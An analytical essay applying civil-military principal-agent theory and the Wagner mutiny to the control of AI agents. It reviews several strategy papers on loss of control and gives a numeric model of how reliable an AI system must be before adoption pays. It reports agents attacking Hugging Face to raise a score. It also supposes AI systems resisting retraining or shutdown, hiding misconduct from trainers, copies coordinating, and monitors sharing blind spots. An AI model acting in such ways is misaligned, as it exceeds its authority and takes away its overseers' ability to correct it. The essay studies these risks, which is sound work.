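### What carries over to AI

Much of Feaver's framework fits an AI agent. The holder gives the agent a task but can't watch every step, and the agent may pursue something different from what the holder meant, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face to get a better score. Feaver's question about how closely to monitor also applies. Close monitoring is more practical with AI, though, because a second system can read everything the first one writes, which no government could do with its generals. But the second system may miss the same things as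 the first, especially if the same company trained both.

Pay and punishment apply less well to AI systems than to generals. A general wants to keep his salary, rank and freedom, and his government can take them away. An AI system has no obvious use for money. A company can threaten to delete or retrain it, but this deters the system only if it acts to avoid deletion or retraining. If it does, the threat may backfire, much as the ministry's order did. Prigozhin acted before he lost his army, and a system with aims of its own could likewise have reason to act before its holder changed them.

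Retraining can change what an AI system tends to do, which gives its holder a power no ruler has had over his officers. This is more like the service culture in *Principled Agents* than like a threat. It could make AI far more reliable than soldiers. But if trainers penalize only the misconduct they notice, they may teach the system to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it.

Political ambition may also matter less. Rulers look for ambitious men with followers, and Prigozhin was visibly one in 2023. The agents in July had no real following and no political programme. A ruler who screened AI systems for something like a desire to govern could miss a system that took over a network for a trivial reason.

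Unlike human forces, AI forces can run copies of the same model, which can weaken the protection a ruler gets from setting two forces to watch each other. Suppose each force has a 1% chance of turning on him in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that both turn in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If both run copies of one model and the same circumstances would set off either copy, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100, and the second force would add almost no protection. Buying models from rival companies should help, but those companies use similar data and methods, so the chance would probably fall between these two figures.

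Copies of an AI model might also find it easier to act together. Watling explains that during the march no Russian faction could predict which way its own men would go, so moving first was extremely dangerous. That uncertainty protects rulers everywhere. A copy has much better grounds for predicting what the others will do, because they are all the same model. Keeping commanders apart to prevent coups, as Saddam did, would be less effective if the commanders were copies that could coordinate without talking.

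### Four attempts to include loss of control

Some writers on strategy have tried to account for AI that its holders don't control. An early example is *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for CNAS by Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy. Danzig accepted that the United States had good reasons to want better technology than its rivals, but denied that superiority is the same as security. He argued that deterrence discourages attacks but does nothing to prevent accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to states that may spend less on safety, and their accidents can harm the United States.

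Danzig expected the American security establishment to lose control of what it created "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". He had little faith in keeping a person involved in each decision. He recommended designing systems so that people could recover from failures, planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and working with opponents to reduce risks on both sides.

This comes close to supplying the missing variable, since the pursuit of superiority itself raises the risk. But Danzig also wrote that nobody could estimate that risk reliably, so a government can't tell how much superiority is too much. He later urged the Pentagon to move faster, saying in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that it didn't need a wake-up call about AI and had to "get out of bed". It is consistent to want the Pentagon to be both fast and careful, but the Pentagon needs to know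 which comes first when the two conflict.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organization that does much work for the American government, wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of mental tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented their argument to a Senate subcommittee. He asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers. The five problems are:

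- a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that prevents any reply
- a shift in the balance of power as some states adopt AGI better than others
- non-experts who can build dangerous weapons with AI's help
- AI that acts as an independent player in the world and may resist being turned off
- instability while states race for a technology they believe will be decisive.

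Mitre cites Horowitz for the second problem, and the fourth is the possibility that Horowitz had set aside in 2018. Mitre lists them separately and doesn't work out what happens to a state that adopts AGI better than its rivals and then finds that the AGI won't obey. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), however, he stressed that progress on one risk could make another worse. Rapid adoption, for instance, might protect a state from falling behind while exposing it to systems it can't control. Horowitz has since worked with Mitre and Predd as a series editor of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), so the two groups are at least in contact.

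*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes loss of control part of a theory of deterrence. It argues that a state racing to build AI far beyond human ability threatens its rivals, because the state can dominate them if it succeeds and the AI may harm everyone if the state loses control of it. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and in the extreme case by bombing its data centres. Each state should expect this and hold back. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

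Their proposal gives rivals a reason to care about each other's safety, which Danzig had only hoped for. But the nuclear analogy is weak, because a state can see a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards, while under this proposal it has to strike beforehand, based on a guess about how close its rival is. OpenAI took more than a week to find out what its own agents were doing in July, so a foreign intelligence service might easily guess wrong. Sabotage might only delay a project that can move to other computers, and bombing a data centre could start the war it was meant to prevent.

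Kempkey and colleagues study conflicts that are not between great powers, and suggest that war itself makes loss of control more likely. Governments under attack have less time to test AI systems and more reason to accept whatever works. They may also give these systems wider access and let them act without approval, especially in fragile states short of competent officials. If something goes wrong in a war zone, outsiders may not see it, may be unable to tell that an AI system caused it, and may have no safe way to reach the computers and shut the system down.

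The paper calls this its most speculative argument and raises several objections to it. Commanders at war might become more cautious about unpredictable weapons, since a failure could be disastrous. Safety measures might reduce performance only slightly, in which case war would give nobody a reason to skip them. AI could strengthen a weak government by improving its records and reducing corruption. Competition between companies may create as much pressure as war does.

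Russia's use of Wagner supports Kempkey and colleagues' argument, though it involved people instead of AI. In 2022, Putin's government gave Prigozhin tens of thousands of convicts and heavy weapons because it was losing men and wanted to avoid an unpopular call-up. The government gave Wagner more freedom to act when it most needed results. Russia had also used Wagner in peacetime, but with a few thousand men, most of them far from Moscow.

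### How reliable is reliable enough?

The cost of disobedience can be put into the same calculation as the cost of falling behind. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a state gains 10 from an AI system that obeys and loses 100 from one that doesn't, and let $r$ be the probability that it obeys. Adopting it pays, compared with doing nothing, if

$$10r-100(1-r)>0$$

which means that $r$ must be above about 91%. Now suppose a rival adopts a similar system, so that abstaining costs the state 5. The right-hand side becomes −5, and the threshold falls to about 86%. With gain $G$, loss $L$ and cost of abstaining $A$, the general condition is

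$$r>\frac{L-A}{G+L}$$

The theories applied to electricity, machine tools and computers in effect set $L$ at zero. If $L$ is zero, any technology that sometimes works is worth adopting, and the only questions are how quickly and how well to adopt it.

| Loss if the system disobeys | No rival | Abstaining costs 5 | Abstaining costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | Always pays | Always pays |
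| 100 | 90.9% | 86.4% | 45.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 94.1% |

The last column describes a government that believes it is about to lose a war. With a possible loss of 100, it would rationally accept a system that is more likely than not to disobey. This example puts Kempkey and colleagues' argument in numbers, and the same reasoning applies to a ruler who arms convicts.

In this example, two rival states could still agree not to adopt. Suppose both have systems that are 88% reliable. A state that adopts can expect to lose 3.2, which is better than losing 5 by abstaining while its rival adopts. But if neither adopts, neither loses anything, so each would be content to abstain if it was confident that the other was abstaining too. An agreement would therefore need inspection but little enforcement. Once reliability passes 91%, each state adopts regardless of what the other does.

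The same arithmetic explains coup-proofing. At 90% reliability, the state above would expect to lose 1 by adopting the system. Heavy restrictions that cut the gain from 10 to 6 but raised reliability to 97% would give it an expected gain of about 2.8. A rival that measured only the system's capabilities would think the state had adopted it badly.

$r$ is the hardest number to estimate. Wagner fought for the Russian state for nine years before it mutinied, and an analyst in May 2023 might have called it perfectly reliable. But even if the chance of mutiny had been 28% every year, there would have been a 5% chance of nine quiet years. To show by the same standard that the yearly chance was below 9%, the analyst would have needed about 32 quiet years. A company can run 32 or even 32,000 tests of an AI system in an afternoon, but no one could have tested Prigozhin that way. The AI tests are informative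 only if the system behaves in them as it would with real power. Wagner's quiet years had a similar limitation, because the ministry had never before been about to take its army away.
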